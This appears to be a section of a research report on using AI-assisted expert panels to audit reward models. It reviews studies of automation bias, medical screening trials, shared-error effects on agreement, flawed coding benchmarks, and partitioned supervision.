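AI help is worth considering because unaided experts overlook a lot. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and language models find errors in long answers. One of its datasets has 222 worked answers to difficult medical exam questions, of which 160 contain an error. A single clinician separated sound answers from flawed ones with an F1 of 0.55, while the best model scored 0.94. Calling every answer sound would have scored 0.44. The clinician correctly described the error in 34% of the flawed answers, compared with 80% for the best model.

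One clinician is a weak baseline, since the reference labels drew on several clinicians and most audits use a panel. The majority vote of three clinicians scored 0.940 at checking individual sentences about surgery, and the best model scored 0.936. But the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

Noticing that something is wrong is easier than identifying the problem. The hardest test used arguments about computer code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Experts identified the real problem in 26% of these arguments, and the best model did so in 40%. Similarly, an expert can pick the better of two answers without noticing that answer's worst error, which is a reason to ask for a short explanation with each choice.

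AI help can raise the share of flaws that people find. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found 27% of the flaws that writers had deliberately put into summaries, and 45% when they also saw critiques from a model. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT also wrote more complete code reviews than contractors working alone.

### Breast screening with a later check

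The best evidence that AI help can improve experts' judgments comes from a Swedish trial that checked radiologists' readings against later diagnoses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers.

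The researchers then counted interval cancers, which screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

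The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

The two measures differ because sensitivity also depends on how many cancers the radiologists find. We can infer from the figures that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If missed, some of the extra cancers might have surfaced only after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are therefore the stricter test of what the radiologists missed.

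The trial is good evidence for AI-supported screening as a whole. It can't show how much the AI improved any one radiologist's judgment, because the AI also changed how many radiologists read each image.

### Physicians who ignore good advice or accept bad advice

Trials in which physicians consult a language model have had less consistent results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A panel assisted in this way would have been hardly more accurate than an unaided one, despite having access to a more accurate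 model.

Less experienced people may gain more from AI help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical Economics describes research in which highly trained experts were the most likely to override algorithmic advice, even after hearing that it was more accurate than they were. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

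Experts can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

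| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did somewhat better, but even the most experienced group got most of these mammograms wrong. The setting was artificial, and real screening software may make errors that are easier or harder to spot.

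Teaching physicians about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that they could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and that the researchers had inserted serious errors into one group's advice. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted it. The group with flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores.

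### How shared errors change the score

If physicians ignore good AI advice, the reference standard stays about as accurate as it would be without AI. Accepting bad advice is a bigger problem for an audit, because the panel can then make the same errors as the reward model.

Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs and the reference is right on 90%. With two answers and no ties, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. If both are wrong on a share s of pairs, then both are right on 0.70 + s, so

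agreement = 0.70 + 2s

| Overlap between the errors | Both wrong | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| As much as chance would produce (independent errors) | 2% | 74% |
| The model makes every error the reference makes | 10% | 90% |

The same reward model looks poor in one audit and excellent in another, even though its accuracy and the reference's are unchanged. Shared errors can also reverse the ranking of two reward models. A model that is right on 85% of pairs, with errors independent of the reference's, would agree with this reference on 78% of pairs. It would rank below the model that is right on 80% but shares all the reference's errors.

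AI help can make experts' errors overlap with the reward model's even while it makes the experts more accurate. Suppose an unaided expert is right on 82% of pairs and makes errors independently of the reward model. The assistant is wrong on 10% of pairs, and the reward model is wrong on those and on another 10%. With help, the expert is right on 90% of the pairs where the assistant is right but only 45% of those where it is wrong, which is about how the very experienced radiologists did.

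The expert's overall accuracy rises from 82% to 85.5%, and agreement with the reward model rises from 69% to 78.5%. If the expert's errors had stayed independent of the reward model's, the higher accuracy would have raised agreement only to about 71%. Most of the increase in agreement therefore comes from the expert adopting mistakes that the reward model also makes.

An auditor can look for this overlap in errors using pairs whose correct answers are already settled. In the first example, the reference and the reward model should both be wrong on about four of 200 pairs if their errors are independent, and on 20 if the reward model makes every error the reference makes.

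### Does checking the AI's answer help?

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts with enough time would catch an AI assistant's mistakes, though most of its 106 freelance participants had to judge questions outside their own knowledge. The 48 questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to investigate.

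Participants' final answers were 74% accurate without the suggestions and 73% accurate with them. GPT-4's own answers were 75% accurate, so accepting all of them would have worked just as well. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after seeing it, and more confident still after doing their research. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert toward the correct answer.

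The researchers also reanalyzed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the MMLU exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This pattern is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. It doesn't prove that they did so, since harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear in the reading task. But if this strategy produced the gain, people were adding their own knowledge without catching many of the assistant's errors, and the gain would disappear once the assistant knew everything they did.

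Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that experts judging questions in their own field may be less susceptible. A family doctor who knows that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together has a reason to doubt an assistant that calls the combination safe. The same doctor might be in much the same position as the freelancers when judging a rarer interaction.

Explanations help people catch errors on some tasks but not others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they then saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

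In another experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six out of ten. Those who saw only its answers were 48.5% accurate, while those who also saw its explanations were 72.5% accurate. The explanations raised the share of the AI's errors that students corrected, from 27.5% to 47.5%. The students could check each step of an explanation against the text of the question. But an explanation of a drug interaction may be logical and still rest on a false claim about the drug, which a physician would have to look up.

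### Evidence without a verdict

A promising approach is to give experts the assistant's evidence but withhold its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of help for non-specialist Prolific raters checking facts in AI-written sentences. It focused on 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time.

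Only one kind of help significantly improved individual raters' overall accuracy, which was to show them search results and quotations from websites:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy reached 84% to 86% on the sentences the AI got right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences it got wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments avoided this harm but did not help when the AI was right.

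By a later round, the pool of raters had practiced the task, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. Physicians working in their own specialty may be more like these practiced raters than like the beginners, so an auditor can't assume that AI help will improve the physicians' judgments.

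Evidence can also mislead experts if the assistant searches only for pages that support its conclusion. An auditor can reduce this risk by having the assistant search for evidence on both answers and by letting experts run their own searches.

### Safeguards in the audit

Throughout the audit, the auditor should randomly assign some pairs to experts who work without help. Jain and colleagues ran a new unaided group when they compared the nine kinds of help and another after the raters had practiced, which let them separate the effect of help from that of practice. Comparing a later assisted round with an earlier unaided one mixes the two effects. The auditor should also randomly assign physicians to work with or without help, because physicians used to an assistant may judge differently without it. Medical Economics mentions evidence that endoscopists' own skills declined after they worked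 with AI.

Comparing assisted with unaided experts requires many labels. With 300 labels from each group on separate pairs, and agreement with the reward model near 75%, the difference in agreement rates has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A higher rate in the assisted group is also ambiguous, because the help may have corrected the experts' errors or introduced the reward model's errors. The experts' accuracy on the pairs with settled answers can show which happened.

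Auditors who record each expert's judgment before showing any help can see who changed their mind and in which direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that did this. Five software engineers reviewed each suspect task in a programming benchmark and formed their own judgment before reading an AI's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, while a separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200.

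Having experts record a first judgment before they see the AI's answer does not by itself prevent deference. The freelancers in *Confirmation Bias* all gave an estimate first and still moved toward GPT-4's wrong answers. In the visual puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. Experts who know help is coming may also put less effort into their first judgments, so these judgments can't fully replace those of a separate unaided group.

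An auditor can directly measure how much experts defer to the assistant by planting errors in its advice. The auditor can take 40 pairs with settled answers, have the assistant argue for the wrong answer in each, and mix them in with the rest. If unaided experts choose correctly on 85% of these pairs and assisted experts on only 55%, the wrong advice has lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. The auditor should warn the experts beforehand that some advice will be wrong and exclude these pairs from the main result. Planted errors may be less convincing than the assistant's natural ones, and they don't show whether the reward model makes the same mistakes.

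An assistant from a different model family than the reward model may share fewer of its errors and is less likely to favor that family's writing. But different companies' models learn from much of the same public text. For example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some tasks or solutions from the same programming benchmark. Before hiring any experts, the auditor should run the assistant and the reward model on the settled pairs and count how often both are wrong. If that happens much more often than expected by chance, another assistant would be a better choice.

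### Outcomes, tests and proofs

All these safeguards need some settled answers, and those should not come from another panel using the same AI assistant. In breast screening, they came from later diagnoses. Outcomes are harder to use for medical advice because a patient can follow only one of the two answers being compared. Many patients who follow dangerous advice also come to no harm, so showing which answer was safer takes many cases.

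Programmers can get an immediate result by running a test suite, a set of automatic checks on what the code does, but the tests can be wrong too. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of its 500 programming tasks, which were taken from real projects. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

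In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct program without that function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI selected because a model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

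OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. In some of these tasks, the tests had the opposite fault and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-assisted review chose it for 4.1%, so the two kinds of reviewer did not miss the same things.

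An auditor who uses tests as the reference should therefore have programmers read samples of both passing and failing solutions. This matters most if the reward model was trained on results from the same tests, because it may have learned the tests' errors. A computer-checked proof is stricter, since it can establish that a program meets a specification for every possible input. But people still have to decide whether the specification covers everything the program should do.

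### Asking experts only to rule answers out

An auditor can ask experts narrower questions that they can answer from their own expertise, instead of helping them with questions beyond it. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is causing a patient's chest pain but may be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments.

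Suppose each question has K possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. The auditor picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer in their field is correct. If the specialist says no, the auditor records that answer as ruled out.

A model that chose the correct answer will always have avoided the one the specialist ruled out. A model that chose a wrong answer will have avoided it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the K − 1 wrong answers. If the model's true accuracy is A, the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out answer is

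q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If there are four answers and the model avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%.

Ruling out one answer provides less information than identifying the correct one. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, the auditor needs

n(1 + (K − 2)/A)

labels of this kind. With four answers and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many. With 16 answers and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many. The auditor can also combine the two kinds of label, giving more weight to whichever estimate is more precise.

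Yin and colleagues tested the method on classifying medical abstracts by disease. Ordinary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 70.4%, ruled-out answers gave 68.8%, and combining them gave 69.7%. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, ruled-out answers gave 10.8% (with a standard error of about 16 points) and ordinary labels gave 19.4%. They generated all these labels from known answers, so the experiments do not show how often real specialists would make mistakes.

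Those mistakes could matter a great deal because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. A one-point error becomes three points with four answers and 15 points with 16 answers. The specialist must also be chosen at random. If experts could choose which answer to reject, they would tend to pick the most obviously wrong one. The model would probably have avoided that answer too, so its estimated accuracy would be too high.

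The method doesn't help with ordinary pairs, because rejecting one of two answers is the same as choosing the other. It could work for a test like RewardBench 2, in which the reward model must find the one correct answer among four. A question about a patient with several illnesses might have one answer that is wrong about the heart, another about the kidneys and a third about a drug interaction. Each specialist could check one randomly assigned answer for errors in their own field, without an AI's help. But the simple formula no longer applies if an answer contains errors in several fields, or if a specialist approves an answer whose error is outside their field.
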